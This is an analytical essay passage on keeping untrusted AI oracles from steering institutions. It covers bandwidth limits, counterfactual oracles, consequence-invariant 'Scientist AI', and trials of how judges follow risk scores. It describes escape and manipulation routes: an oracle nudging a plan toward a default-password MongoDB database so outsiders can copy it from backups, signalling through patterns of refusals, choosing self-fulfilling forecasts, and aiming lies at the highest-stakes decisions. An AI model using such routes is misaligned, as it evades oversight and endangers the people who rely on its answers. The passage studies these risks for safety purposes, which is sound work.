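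In their example, a firm wants investors to approve as many of its projects as possible. Half the projects are good and half are bad. A good one earns the investors 1 and a bad one loses them 7, so they approve a project only if it is good with probability at least 7/8. If the firm can send one message about each project, its best strategy is the same as the prosecutor's. The firm calls every good project good, along with one in seven of the bad ones, and the investors approve 4/7 of all projects, or about 57%.

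Now suppose the firm can send only half as many yes/no messages as it has projects. If it sends one message about each of half the projects and none about the rest, the investors approve 2/7 of all projects, or about 29%. It does better by sending one message about each pair. The message is always "good" if both projects are good, never if both are bad, and one time in six if only one is good. After a "good" message, each project in the pair is good with probability 7/8, so the investors approve both. This happens for a third of the pairs, so they approve about 33% of all projects.

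The firm can improve on this by tying more projects together in each set of messages. Le Treust and Tomala prove that as the number of projects grows, the share approved can get as close as the firm likes to 51.9% but can't exceed it. More generally, they prove that the average information a persuader conveys per decision can't exceed the channel's capacity divided by the number of decisions. As that limit approaches zero, the persuader gains almost nothing from communicating.

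Bandwidth limits persuasion, but halving the number of messages reduced the firm's success only from about 57% to 52%. The full strategy needs only 0.69 bits per project, so half a bit covers most of it. The prosecutor needs 0.28 bits per defendant. A rule that allowed him one yes/no answer per defendant wouldn't constrain him, because that is more than three times the capacity he can use.

A limit on the total number of bits would constrain the prosecutor. With 100 bits for 1,000 defendants, or 0.1 bits each, he could get at most about 42% of them convicted, according to Le Treust and Tomala's formula. This is well below 60%, but still more than the 30% who are guilty. To protect the defendants properly, the court would have to cut his bandwidth much further, and then even an honest prosecutor couldn't tell the court much.

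A limit on total information also lets the persuader choose where to use it. Le Treust and Tomala extend their result to a mixture of different decisions and find that the capacity limits the information sent about all of them together. Suppose a regulator asks an oracle 1,000 yes/no questions about drugs and somehow limits it to ten bits overall. A hostile oracle could still answer ten questions in full, and it would choose the ten with the highest stakes. If one drug mattered more than all the others combined, the limit would hardly protect anyone.

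### The choice of database

Another form of the reply concerns how an oracle with very little influence could find a decision worth influencing. It came up in a forum discussion of *How to safely use an optimizer* (Fischer, 2024). Fischer wants to get long and useful outputs, such as designs for machines, from an untrusted oracle. He assumes that many outputs would do the job and that only a few of these are dangerous, because a dangerous output must be highly optimised for some other goal.

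Fischer's method uses a random rule that permits only one in every m possible outputs. Suppose a trillion outputs would do the job, a thousand of them are dangerous and m is a billion. The rule then leaves about a thousand acceptable outputs, and the chance that it leaves any dangerous ones is at most one in a million. Like a short list of answers, the method protects people by limiting the oracle to a small set of options that it didn't choose. Fischer concedes that it isn't clear how to choose m in practice.

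Gwern, a commenter, argued that dangerous outputs are common because most plans have security holes. Suppose someone asks the oracle for a plan to cure cancer, and the plan needs a database. Either MongoDB or PostgreSQL would work, but in Gwern's account MongoDB came with a default username and password, which users tend to leave unchanged. If the oracle can secretly influence just one yes/no choice, it picks MongoDB every time. Reviewers find nothing wrong with the plan, and the oracle's stated reasons for preferring MongoDB are true. Outsiders then find the unprotected database and copy the oracle from its backups.

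Another commenter in the thread on *How to safely use an optimizer* answered that this would take far more than one bit of influence, because the choice of database is an important bit, not a random one. If Fischer's rule leaves two acceptable plans, the oracle can choose between them but can't change whichever details it likes.

If a plan consists of 1,000 yes/no details, choosing which one to change takes about ten bits. An oracle that can only choose between two random plans has one bit. If half of all acceptable plans use MongoDB, there is a 75% chance that at least one of the two does, so the oracle can raise the risk of a MongoDB plan from 50% to 75%.

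This answers Gwern's claim about what one bit can do, but not the problem of the high starting risk. Gwern stressed that even a neutral oracle would be dangerous if half of all reasonable plans let it out. Fischer thought ordinary precautions would be enough, such as keeping the oracle's computer off the internet and carrying out the plan on a different one. Gwern replied that people would once have been less enthusiastic about connecting language models to the internet, but had done it anyway.

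The oracle can also refuse to answer. Another commenter pointed out that a pattern of answers and refusals carries one bit per question, and wondered whether an oracle could conquer the world with "one awkwardly delivered kilobyte", which would take about 8,000 questions. Fischer agreed, and thought the total could be much larger if people let the oracle trick them into asking many questions.

The argument that an important bit is hard to select applies to a long plan, where the oracle has to find the one detail that matters among thousands. It doesn't apply when a regulator asks whether to approve a drug for ten million patients, because the regulator has already selected the important bit by asking the question. The regulator can make that bit less important without changing the channel, for instance by first approving the drug for a few hundred patients and asking again after seeing the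 results.

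## The case that what matters is why the system answers as it does

The prosecutor who steers the judge and the firm that steers its investors both want a particular decision. Supporters of a third view think the danger comes from this motive, and that a short answer is safe if and only if the system giving it has no interest in what the answer brings about.

Suppose an investigator with no stake in the verdict replaces the prosecutor, and his results are wrong for a random 17.5% of guilty defendants and 17.5% of innocent ones. They give the judge 0.28 bits of information per defendant, the same as the prosecutor's, so a limit on bandwidth would treat the two men identically. But with the investigator, the judge decides 82.5% of cases correctly instead of 70%, and out of 100 defendants she convicts about 12 innocent people instead of 30.

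One way to get a disinterested oracle is to accept that it pursues rewards and make sure the effects of its answers never earn it any. Another is to train a system that pursues nothing.

### The counterfactual oracle

Armstrong and O'Rourke take the first approach with the counterfactual oracle. After the oracle answers a question, a random event determines whether anyone will read the answer. Usually the operators end the episode with a reward of zero, switch the oracle off, and only then read what it wrote. Occasionally, in an "erasure", nobody reads the answer. An automated system instead stores it, waits for the actual outcome, and rewards the oracle for accuracy.

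If I_E is 1 when an erasure happens and 0 otherwise, and R is the reward for accuracy, the oracle receives

I_E × R.

The oracle can be rewarded only when nobody reads its answer. An answer that persuaded someone to release the oracle could work only after the oracle had already received a reward of zero. The oracle therefore does best by answering as if nobody will ever read the answer.

This depends on the oracle not knowing, when it answers, whether an erasure will happen. If it knew that someone would read the answer, it would get zero reward whatever it wrote and would have no reason to be accurate. Armstrong and O'Rourke also assume the oracle can't manipulate the automated system. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* applies a similar idea to AI agents, which would work out the best action in a deliberately altered model of the world and then take that action in the real one.

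The reward also has to make honest forecasts pay. Armstrong and O'Rourke use a proper scoring rule, which is a way of scoring a forecast o of an uncertain quantity F so that the expected score is highest when o is the expected value of F. A common example is squared error with a minus sign:

S(F, o) = −(F − o)².

Let F be 1 if a drug works and 0 if it doesn't, and suppose the oracle puts the chance that it works at 0.7. If its report o is scored by −(F − o)², reporting 0.7 gives an expected score of −(0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7²) = −0.21. Reporting 0.5 would give −0.25 and reporting 1 would give −0.30, so the honest report is best. If the score were −|F − o| instead, reporting 0.7 would give −0.42 and reporting 1 would give −0.30. The oracle would do better by exaggerating, so this isn't a proper scoring rule.

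Squared error is one of a family of proper scores. For any strictly convex function g with derivative g′, the score g(o) + (F − o) × g′(o) is proper. Choosing g(o) = o² gives 2Fo − o², which differs from squared error only by the term F². Armstrong and O'Rourke point out that the oracle has no influence over F², so the term doesn't change the best forecast. This holds only because nobody reads the answer. If people read it and reacted, the oracle could also raise its score by changing F, for instance by making F easier to predict.

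The design works through the reward, so the answer can be any length. The operators can ask many questions under one erasure event and add up the scores. They can also ask for the most likely value of some quantity and its probability.

### A forecast of what would have happened

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the design on a small neural network with one hidden layer of 128 neurons, which had to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. If nobody sees the prediction, company number i makes 26 − i, so profits run from 25 down to 0. If the prediction is public, investors and consumers react to it, and the company makes

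0.7 × unaided profit + 0.6 × prediction.

Suppose a company would make 6 if left alone, but 4.2 + 0.6p if the oracle publishes a prediction of p. If the oracle predicts 6, the company makes 4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8. If it predicts 7.8, the company makes about 8.9, so that prediction is wrong too. The only prediction that comes true is 10.5, the solution of p = 4.2 + 0.6p. It is self-fulfilling, meaning that it becomes true, or truer, because people act on it. A forecaster who kept revising the forecast to match the latest result would go from 6 to 7.8, 8.9, 9.5 and so on towards 10.5, and each revision would look like the correction of an ordinary error.

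The network learned only from erased cases, and its error on those fell to zero. Its published predictions were still too low. For example, it kept predicting 6 for a company that then made 7.8. According to the formula, a fully trained network's published predictions are all too low by 30% of the unaided profit, which gives a mean squared error of about 19 if every company comes up equally often. Armstrong and O'Rourke chose the strength of the public's reaction, so the experiment shows how the design behaves but not how much real forecasts affect profits.

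Whether 6 is a good answer depends on what someone wants it for. It is the right answer for a lender who wants to know how the company would do without publicity, but not for an investor who wants to know what the company will make after the announcement.

The same thing can happen with one bit. Suppose a banking supervisor asks an oracle whether a bank will fail this month, and publishes the answer. If the answer is "yes", depositors withdraw their money and the bank fails, but if it is "no", they leave their money in and the bank survives. Either answer would be correct, so an oracle rewarded for the accuracy of its published answers would get full marks for both. It could choose between them for some other reason, and its record would still show that it had been right. A counterfactual oracle has no such freedom, because it has to report what the bank would do if nobody heard the answer.

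### What the erased cases cost

The automated system can reward the oracle only for something the system can observe. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of the question "will this medical treatment work". The answer is useful only if, after an erasure, someone tests the treatment and the automated system receives the result.

Suppose a drug has a 0.8 chance of working, but the regulator would test it in only one erased case in four, and the automated system records untested drugs as failures. The oracle gets its best expected score by reporting 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2. A regulator with a threshold of 0.5 would refuse the drug. The oracle would have correctly forecast what the system would record, but the regulator wanted to know whether the drug works.

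The regulator therefore still has to run some of the trials that it hoped the oracle would replace. With an erasure rate of 1%, a regulator that asks about 1,000 drugs would have to test about ten of them without seeing the oracle's answer. That may be worthwhile, but the oracle learns only from questions whose answers are erased, so it would take about 100,000 questions to produce 1,000 training examples. A higher erasure rate speeds up learning but wastes more answers.

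Armstrong and O'Rourke rule out letting staff put a question to another oracle after the first oracle's answer is erased. In the company example, the second oracle would usually publish a forecast of 6 and the company would make 7.8. The first oracle could predict this and forecast about 7.8, which is no longer the profit the company would make without any oracle's influence.

The design therefore suits questions that events will settle anyway, such as next year's profits. It is expensive for questions about what would happen if an institution did something it wouldn't otherwise do, and many high-stakes decisions depend on such questions.

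### Scientist AI

Armstrong and O'Rourke assume that the oracle acts to get its reward. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose Scientist AI, a system without goals. It has a world model, which generates theories to explain data, and an inference machine, which uses those theories to estimate the probability that an answer to a question is true. Its basic output is therefore a single number.

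The system is meant to average the predictions of different theories, weighting each theory by how well it fits the data and how short it is. Each extra bit of length halves a theory's initial weight. Suppose two theories fit a drug's trial results equally well, but one gives the drug a 0.9 chance of working and the other 0.1. If the more favourable theory is one bit shorter, it gets twice the weight, and the average is about 0.63. Bengio and colleagues warn that ordinary training can produce a system that puts all its weight on one of several equally good explanations, which here could mean reporting 0.9 or 0.1.

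The system also has to separate facts from claims. If a drug company writes that its drug works, the training data record that the company wrote this. Whether the drug works is a separate, unobserved fact, and the system has to estimate the probability that it does.

Bengio and colleagues define a system as goal-directed if it prefers one outcome to another, all else being equal. They say that a classifier trained in the standard way, to give high probability to what was observed, has no goal, but one that artificially gives one class twice the weight of another has a preference. This affects where an institution should put its values. If developers trained a drug predictor to treat misses as nine times as bad as false alarms, the predictor would have a preference. A Scientist AI would instead report the plain probability, and the regulator would decide how to weigh misses against false alarms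 when it set the decision threshold.

### Consequence-invariant training

In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) turn the proposal into a formal argument about the predictor, the part that produces the probabilities. They call it disinterested because it has no stake in the outcomes of its predictions. They also call it honest, meaning "calibrated, fair, and non-strategic", so an honest predictor can still be wrong.

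They try to ensure this through consequence-invariant training, in which the real-world effects of a system's answers never influence how developers update it. Developers train the predictor on a fixed dataset and adjust it only to bring its answers closer to the probabilities the data support. They may not reward, penalise or select a version of the predictor because of what its answers cause or what they expect those answers to cause.

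This rule excludes some practices that look harmless. A developer breaks it by testing ten versions in hospitals and keeping the one whose patients did best. Keeping the version whose forecasts proved most accurate in use also breaks it, because a forecaster can become more accurate by making events more predictable. So does training a chatbot on people's ratings, because the chatbot is then rewarded for an answer's effect on the reader. Restricting that chatbot to "yes" and "no" would not make it disinterested. Bengio and colleagues would not start from an existing language model either, because a system that learns to imitate human writing may also pick up human drives such as self-preservation.

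The predictor may still forecast the effects of its own answers. Developers can train it on such questions as long as the target is the probability supported by the fixed data. If people later observe the effects, developers can include them as ordinary observations in a larger dataset for another training run.

An example in the 2026 paper shows why accuracy alone isn't enough. A value moves one step left or right at a time, and its chance of moving right is whatever probability the predictor announces, within limits of 0.25 and 0.75. Any forecast in that range is exactly correct, so the predictor would pass any accuracy test whichever one it chose. If it always announced 0.75, the value would move about 50 steps to the right over 100 moves. It could instead hold the value near +5 by announcing 0.75 whenever the value was lower and 0.25 whenever it was higher.

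The formal definition of consequence-invariance deals with this by using symmetry. If future outcomes can be swapped without changing the past or any prior probabilities, training must treat a predictor and its swapped counterpart alike. In the example, left and right are mirror images, so a predictor that fully respects the symmetry and pushes right at +3 must push left equally hard at −3. It therefore can't steer towards +5 from both −3 and +3, since that would require pushing right at both.

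Bengio and colleagues point out that the predictor could still steer towards zero, since zero is its own mirror image. They require the symmetry only of the training process, because a partly trained predictor will almost certainly make lopsided errors. They do not analyse how many symmetries real situations have, although the strength of the protection depends on that number.

### The guardrail and the bound on dangerous predictors

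An honest answer can do harm, for example by telling someone how to make a weapon. Bengio and colleagues therefore put a guardrail around the predictor. Before releasing an answer, a separate program uses the predictor to estimate how likely a specified harm would be with and without its release. If releasing the answer would raise the risk too much, the program withholds it. People choose which harm to specify, and the program accounts for consequences through a written rule that an auditor can read.

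The measure of risk is the log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability of the harm. Suppose the designers let an answer raise the log-odds by at most 0.5. If the probability of harm is 1% without the answer and 2% with it, the log-odds rise by 0.70 and the program withholds the answer. If the probability rises only to 1.2%, the increase is 0.18 and the program releases the answer. But ten answers that each added 0.18 would take the probability from 1% to about 6%. Bengio and colleagues accept that the limit on single answers doesn't guarantee that the total risk is safe, so designers have to check or assume that separately.

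The rule also treats withholding as the safe choice. That is often wrong for a regulator considering the only drug for a deadly disease, because patients may die while it waits. Bengio and colleagues say that cases where silence carries risk need their own analysis.

The guardrail relies on the predictor's own estimates of harm, so a predictor that underestimated harm in the wrong places could get past it. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if using it, even behind the guardrail, raises the log-odds of the specified harm by more than a set amount compared with releasing no answers at all. They prove that, at any point in training,

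probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R.

All possible predictors can be grouped by how far their answers are from the honest ones, as measured by the training objective. R is the largest fraction of any group that is dangerous before training starts. C is the most by which training can multiply the dangerous fraction of any group. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability of getting a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million.

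Nobody knows the real values of R and C, and Bengio and colleagues say that neither can be computed directly in practice. Assuming a limit C exists, the proof takes only a few lines of algebra, so the argument depends on the reasons for expecting both numbers to be small. Bengio and colleagues expect R to be small because the harms they have in mind need many coordinated errors, and C to be small because consequence-invariant training gives no signal towards dangerous predictors. Testers could refute a small value of R by finding many dangerous predictors in one group, but an unsuccessful search wouldn't confirm it.

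The bound covers only goals that arise inside the predictor. It leaves out mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, people who misuse honest answers, hostile queries, groups of predictors that interact, and agents that someone builds on top of a predictor. It also measures safety against what the data support, so if the data contain no evidence of a hazard, even a perfect predictor will miss it. So far, the step that separates facts from claims exists only as a list of requirements.

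The omission of honest mistakes matters a great deal to an institution that acts on each answer, because a disinterested oracle that wrongly calls a drug effective harms the same patients as an oracle that lies about it. But a disinterested oracle's mistakes aren't aimed at the drugs that matter most. Suppose two oracles each answer wrongly about ten drugs in 1,000, and the ten most widely used drugs go to 30% of all patients. Random mistakes would affect 1% of patients on average, while a malicious oracle could choose its ten mistakes to affect 30%. Both oracles would have the same bandwidth and error rate, so a regulator who looked only at the error rate would trust them equally.

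### Whether an oracle could still come to care about its effects

As with Alice's episodic reward, developers can't be sure that the trained system pursues only what they rewarded. The counterfactual oracle is safe if it maximises the reward Armstrong and O'Rourke describe. If training left it with some other goal, it could pursue that goal through the answers people read, which are nearly all of them. Bengio and colleagues raised a related worry in 2025, that an oracle trying to maximise its long-term accuracy might do so by making the world more predictable.

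The 2025 paper replies that Scientist AI keeps no memory between questions, so the same question always gets the same answer and the system has nowhere to store a plan. It also argues that each question has only one correct probability, which leaves the system no room to choose an answer for its effects. The exception is a question with an impossible premise. A conditional probability is one probability divided by another, and if the premise has probability zero, the result is zero divided by zero and any answer satisfies the training objective. The guardrail should therefore reject questions whose premises are contradictory or extremely unlikely.

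Bengio and colleagues also argue that a preference for simpler theories works against hidden goals. A theory that needs ten extra bits to encode a hidden goal starts with 1/1,024 of the weight of the same theory without it, and an elaborate goal would need far more than ten. They add that the network has limited computing power, so any computation spent on secret planning would make its predictions worse elsewhere. They say the threat of hidden goals needs more research.

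However, the penalty for length applies to the theories, and a goal could instead be hidden in the neural network that approximates the calculation. The 2026 paper addresses this possibility. Its predictor can support an answer with explanatory statements in ordinary language, each with a probability that contributes to the final one. Bengio and colleagues argue that a hidden goal would have to appear in these explanations or else produce a sustained pattern of errors, which the training objective penalises. They concede that a network could hold beliefs that it can't put into words, so they have only partly solved the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, which is how to get a model to report what it believes.

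They also admit that their formal condition is hard to test or certify from a system's answers alone. A regulator with a finished oracle and a record of its past answers could not establish that it was disinterested. Better evidence would be the training code, the data and the developers' reasons for keeping one version and discarding others. Even these would show only that the developers gave the system no reason to pursue particular effects, which makes such a goal less likely but does not rule it out.

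### Whether an indifferent forecast can be neutral

A predictor with no goals still has to give the banking supervisor some answer, and depositors will react to it. In 2025 Bengio and colleagues acknowledged that when several predictions would each come true if made, even a purely predictive AI effectively chooses one. They proposed asking it about a hypothetical world in which the prediction has no influence, as with the counterfactual oracle. A second copy of the system would then judge whether releasing the answer could cause harm, for example by swaying an election, and the operators could withhold it.

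In the 2026 paper, the predictor instead treats releasing a forecast as an action with its own effects, and the program around it searches for a number that will still be right after people have reacted. For the company that would make 6 unaided, this program would publish 10.5, while a counterfactual oracle would publish 6. If several numbers qualify, the program chooses between them by explicit, audited criteria, such as which one makes the specified harm least likely.

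For the bank, this would mean announcing that failure is unlikely, because the announcement itself makes failure unlikely. Bengio and colleagues regard the choice as acceptable because it is made by a written rule that an auditor can inspect. But the published forecast is then partly a policy decision, and depositors who took it for a neutral estimate would be mistaken.

Sometimes no forecast passes the test. Suppose a health agency vaccinates a city if the forecast probability of an outbreak is at least 0.5, and vaccination cuts the real probability from 0.8 to 0.1. Any forecast of 0.5 or more leads the agency to vaccinate, which lowers the real probability to 0.1. Any forecast below 0.5 leads it to do nothing, so the real probability stays at 0.8. Every forecast is therefore wrong once the agency has responded to it.

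One option that Bengio and colleagues suggest for such cases is to publish the number that comes closest to being right. Here that number is just below 0.5. It is wrong by about 0.3, while any forecast of 0.5 or more is wrong by at least 0.4. The agency would then do nothing, and the city would face the 0.8 risk. If the agency would also have done nothing without a forecast, the guardrail wouldn't block the number, because releasing it adds no harm.

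The agency can avoid this by asking instead for the probability of an outbreak if it vaccinates and the probability if it doesn't. The answers are 0.1 and 0.8, and both remain correct whatever the agency decides.

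## Whether officials follow the scores they are shown

The health agency in that example acts on every forecast of 0.5 or more, whatever else it knows. People who think officials still make the decision reply that most officials don't work this way. A judge who sees a risk score also sees the police report, may hear from lawyers on both sides, and has to answer for the result. A wrong score then does harm only if it changes a decision the judge would otherwise have made correctly.

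*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) reports that the supreme courts of Indiana (2010) and Wisconsin (2016) allowed risk scores in criminal sentencing because judges keep discretion over how to use them. The Wisconsin court acknowledged that the tool in its case was imperfect and relied on judges to weigh the score for each defendant.

This safeguard works only if officials can disregard a bad score in practice as well as in law. Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026), in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, propose a way to measure this, which they call algorithmic sensitivity. It is how much a human decision changes when the official sees a more favourable score for the same case:

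AS = E[Y(higher score) − Y(lower score)],

where Y is 1 if the decision is favourable and 0 if it isn't. If officials decide favourably in 40% of cases when they see the higher score and in 30% when they see the lower one, AS is 0.1. The measure doesn't require anyone to know which decision was correct.

Algorithmic sensitivity (AS) is one part of institutional leverage. If a favourable and an unfavourable decision lead to outcomes that differ by B, changing the score changes the expected outcome by AS × B. An institution could therefore make very high-stakes decisions and still be safe from its oracle if AS were close enough to zero.

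### An experiment in college admissions

Lee and colleagues measured algorithmic sensitivity at a highly selective US university that received 19,545 applications in its main admissions round for 2022. Many applicants no longer submitted test scores, so the university instead gave its admissions officers an estimate of each applicant's chance of admission, made by a model trained on past decisions. The officers saw this estimate as a decile from 1 to 10, which carries at most 3.3 bits.

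Lee and colleagues built two models by the same method, one from a single year of past applications and the other from two years. The models were about equally accurate overall, but they put 73% of applicants in different deciles, with an average gap of about one and a half deciles across all applicants. For each applicant, a random draw decided which model's score the officers saw, and the officers didn't know which model it came from. This design let the researchers vary the scores without deliberately showing officers scores that were too low, which would have knowingly disadvantaged some applicants.

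Among the 14,305 applicants whose two scores differed, showing officers the higher score raised the chance of admission by an estimated 0.42 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.33, so the true effect could easily be zero. If officers relied on the scores, a wider gap between the two should have had a larger effect, but it didn't. Showing the first model's score was associated with a 3.7-point lower chance of admission when that score was three deciles higher than the other, and a 2.8-point higher chance when it was four deciles higher.

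Because this university admits so few people, a small effect in percentage points can be a large change in an applicant's chances. Among the applicants whose scores differed, it admitted about 4.4% when officers saw the higher score and 4.0% when they saw the lower one. The 95% confidence interval extends to about 1.1 percentage points, so the data don't rule out that a favourable score improves an applicant's chances by a quarter. Lee and colleagues claim only to have excluded effects larger than about one point.

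It is also unclear why the effect was small. Officers may have ignored the score, or they may have used it but treated a difference of a decile or two as noise. Admission rates rose steadily with the displayed score, which Lee and colleagues take as evidence that it was a meaningful input. But the models predict what officers usually decide, so the rates would have risen in the same way even if nobody had looked at the scores.

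The university used no cut-off at any stage, so no score automatically advanced or eliminated an applicant. Officers treated the score as a rough guide to which applications deserved early attention. If the university had rejected everyone in the bottom three deciles unread, whether an applicant was admitted could have depended on which model supplied the score, even with the same models and officers. The experiment therefore supports the view that officials still make the decision when their institution has taken care to leave it to them.

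### Bail hearings in Wisconsin and Utah

Judges in many US courts receive a recommendation as well as a score. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi draw on a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, in concluding that such tools have had at most modest effects. The trial used the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which rates a defendant's risks of missing a court date, committing a new crime, and committing a violent crime, based on age and criminal history. A formula turns these ratings into a recommendation. The judge can release the defendant on a signed promise to return, called a signature bond, or demand a cash deposit.

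*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) reports the first results, from 1,891 cases. Court staff gave the judge the PSA only if the case number ended in an even digit. The judge granted a signature bond in 705 of the 943 cases without the PSA and in 705 of the 948 cases with it, about 75% either way.

However, *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports figures from the same trial showing that individual decisions changed. Where the PSA recommended cash bail, the judge imposed it in 43% of cases without seeing the recommendation and in 52% after seeing it. Where the PSA recommended a signature bond, the judge imposed cash bail in 15% of cases without seeing the recommendation and in 11% after seeing it. These shifts cancelled out, so the total number of people given cash bail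 barely changed even though the PSA had some effect on who received it.

The trial also shows why frequent agreement with a score is poor evidence that officials follow it. The judge agreed with the PSA in 75.5% of cases when it was shown and 69.9% when it was not. Agreement was high even without the PSA because a judge and a formula that consider similar facts often reach the same answer. Only the difference of 5.6 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.0, measures the PSA's influence.

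The judge departed from the PSA's recommendation in 30.1% of cases without seeing the PSA and in 24.5% of cases after seeing it. If seeing a recommendation never turned the judge against it, the following rate, meaning the share of cases in which the judge adopted a recommendation they would otherwise have rejected, was 5.6 out of 30.1, or about 19%.

A later trial in Utah, with 9,855 cases, tested the same tool with judges who knew much less about the defendants. In Dane County, the judge held a hearing and could learn from the defence about a defendant's job and family. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports that Utah judges made the first bail decision on paper, from the charges, a short sworn statement by the police and whatever records they looked up themselves. Where the PSA recommended release without cash bail, judges granted it in about 20% of cases when they weren't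 shown the PSA and in 28% when they were. With roughly 5,000 cases in each group, this difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

By the same calculation, the following rate in Utah was only about 10%, even though judges there had less information of their own. Utah judges were far stricter than the PSA, which recommended release in about two-thirds of cases, and they may have had settled views about bail that no score was likely to change. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of information, since the two places also differ in their laws, judges and defendants, but it does show that having little information isn't enough to make officials follow a score.

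The results of both trials could differ from what would happen if a court used the PSA in every case. Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, point out that the Dane County trial involved a single judge, who saw the PSA in only half the cases. A judge who wants to treat defendants consistently might ignore information that is available for only some of them.

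In one of Raji and Liu's models, a judge ignores the tool until it has appeared in more than a certain share of past cases, and follows it every time after that. Suppose the share is 60%. A trial that shows the judge the tool's recommendation in half of all cases would find almost no effect, yet the same judge would follow every recommendation once the court adopted the tool fully. The model is deliberately simple, and nobody has shown that judges behave like this, but it means a small effect in a trial isn't an upper limit on the effect in use.

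### Sentencing in Virginia

Virginia's courts have used risk scores in sentencing since the early 2000s, so they offer evidence about full adoption. The state wanted to keep low-risk, nonviolent offenders out of prison, so its sentencing guidelines recommended diversion (a punishment other than jail or prison) for offenders who scored below a cut-off. Judges could accept or reject the recommendation.

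*Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) compared offenders just below a risk-score cut-off with those just above it. The two groups pose almost the same risk, so any sharp difference in their sentences must come from the recommendation. Offenders just below the cut-off were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. For sex offenders, the guidelines instead allowed longer sentences above a cut-off, and offenders just above it received sentences 34% longer than those just below.

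So a one-point difference in a score could add substantial time to someone's prison sentence, even though a judge made the decision. But judges often rejected the tool's recommendations. Fewer than half of the offenders it recommended for diversion were diverted, and Stevenson and Doleac found that judges seemed to use the scores less over time.

Judges consistently departed from the tool by treating young people leniently. Age is one of the best predictors of reoffending, so young offenders get high scores, but judges have traditionally treated youth as a reason for mercy. Stevenson and Doleac estimate that full compliance would have raised young offenders' chance of incarceration by 15 percentage points relative to older offenders, but the actual rise was 4 points. This is good evidence that officials still make the decision themselves, because the judges were pursuing an aim that the score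 left out.

The scores changed how sentences were distributed among defendants but did not reduce the overall use of prison for nonviolent offenders, and Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that they reduced reoffending. A reader could again mistake an average effect of zero for a lack of influence.

### A recommendation that contained no new information

In Virginia and Dane County, judges received the recommendation together with a score, so either could have changed their minds. Kentucky happened to introduce the two at different times. Its judges were already receiving each defendant's predicted risk before June 2011, when they also began to receive a recommendation not to set money bail if the risk was low or moderate.

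Albright (2024), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, compared how decisions changed for these defendants and for high-risk defendants, who got no such recommendation. Decisions not to set money bail rose by 10 to 15 percentage points, or about 50%. In another version of the paper, the increase is 30–40% for defendants near the cut-off between moderate and high risk. The exact size depends on the method, but both estimates are large.

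In Shannon's terms, the recommendation carried zero bits, because it followed automatically from a risk level that the judge already had.

Albright's explanation is that the recommendation changed the consequences of a mistake for the judge. The public sees the mistake when a judge releases someone who then commits a violent crime, but nobody can see it when a judge jails someone who would have caused no trouble. A recommendation to release lets the judge share the blame with the legislature that introduced the recommendations. Judges whom Stevenson and Doleac interviewed in Virginia described the same imbalance.

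A recommendation could change a judge's decision without changing the judge's estimate of the risk. Suppose the judge assigns a loss of 1 to setting money bail unnecessarily and a loss of 4 to releasing someone who reoffends. The judge then sets bail when the probability of reoffending exceeds 1/(1 + 4), or 0.2. If the recommendation halves the second loss to 2, the threshold rises to 1/(1 + 2), or about 0.33. A defendant with a probability of 0.25 would then no longer have to pay bail.

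This is a problem for anyone who wants to make an oracle safer by shortening its answers. A drug regulator's oracle could report a 0.7 probability that a drug works, or answer "yes" when asked whether to approve it. The "yes" carries less information, but it recommends an action, and officials who take that action can blame the oracle if it turns out badly. If regulators respond as Kentucky's judges apparently did, the "yes" could influence them more than the probability would.

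Errors in recommendations can also affect decisions. Albright cites a 2012 study by Bushway, Owens and Piehl of sentencing guidelines, an older and simpler kind of recommendation. The study found that calculation mistakes that made the recommendations too high or too low affected the sentences judges imposed.

### How much protection discretion gives

The results from Dane County and Kentucky are closer than they look, although supporters of the view that officials keep the decision can cite Dane County and critics can cite Kentucky. Lenient decisions in Kentucky rose by 10 to 15 percentage points, a 50% increase, which implies that judges had been lenient in 20–30% of these cases. In the other 70–80%, where they would otherwise have set money bail, they followed the recommendation between one time in eight and one time in five. The rate in Dane County was also about one in five.

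On these figures, when a recommendation differed from what judges would have decided without it, they rejected it at least four times out of five. That is a real safeguard. Suppose an oracle falsely answers "yes" about a useless drug that a regulator would otherwise have refused, and approving the drug would cause a loss of B. A regulator that always obeyed the oracle would lose B, while one that followed it against its own judgement one time in five would lose 0.2B on average.

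This kind of discretion cuts the expected harm by a factor of five, but the remaining harm still grows in proportion to B. The calculation assumes that regulators are as independent as these judges, but nobody has measured whether they are.

The rate at which officials follow scores also covers only cases in which they have their own judgement to compare with the machine's. Officials who are unsure might follow an oracle much more often. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a 1975 study in which judges claimed to weigh many factors when setting bail but appeared to rely almost entirely on the prosecutor's recommendation. A judge who does not follow a risk score may be relying on another short answer, such as the prosecutor's.

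### Whether officials reject the wrong answers

Discretion protects people best if officials mainly override the algorithm's mistakes. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2025), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, tested whether judges do this in bail decisions in a US city. They found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of those did no better than if they had overridden it at random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm.

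Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that the more successful judges were less likely to release defendants who faced violent charges or whose cases had aggravating circumstances. The less successful judges were more likely to jail people with out-of-state addresses, a poor predictor of whether a defendant will cause trouble before trial. Both groups used information the algorithm did not, but only the more successful judges chose information that helped. The study covered just 62 judges, so this explanation is less certain than the overall finding.

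Random overrides still weaken a hostile oracle, but they can't target its lies. Against the malicious oracle that answers wrongly about the ten most widely used drugs, a regulator that overrides one answer in five at random would on average stop two of the ten lies. It would also override about one in five of the honest answers about the other 990 drugs.

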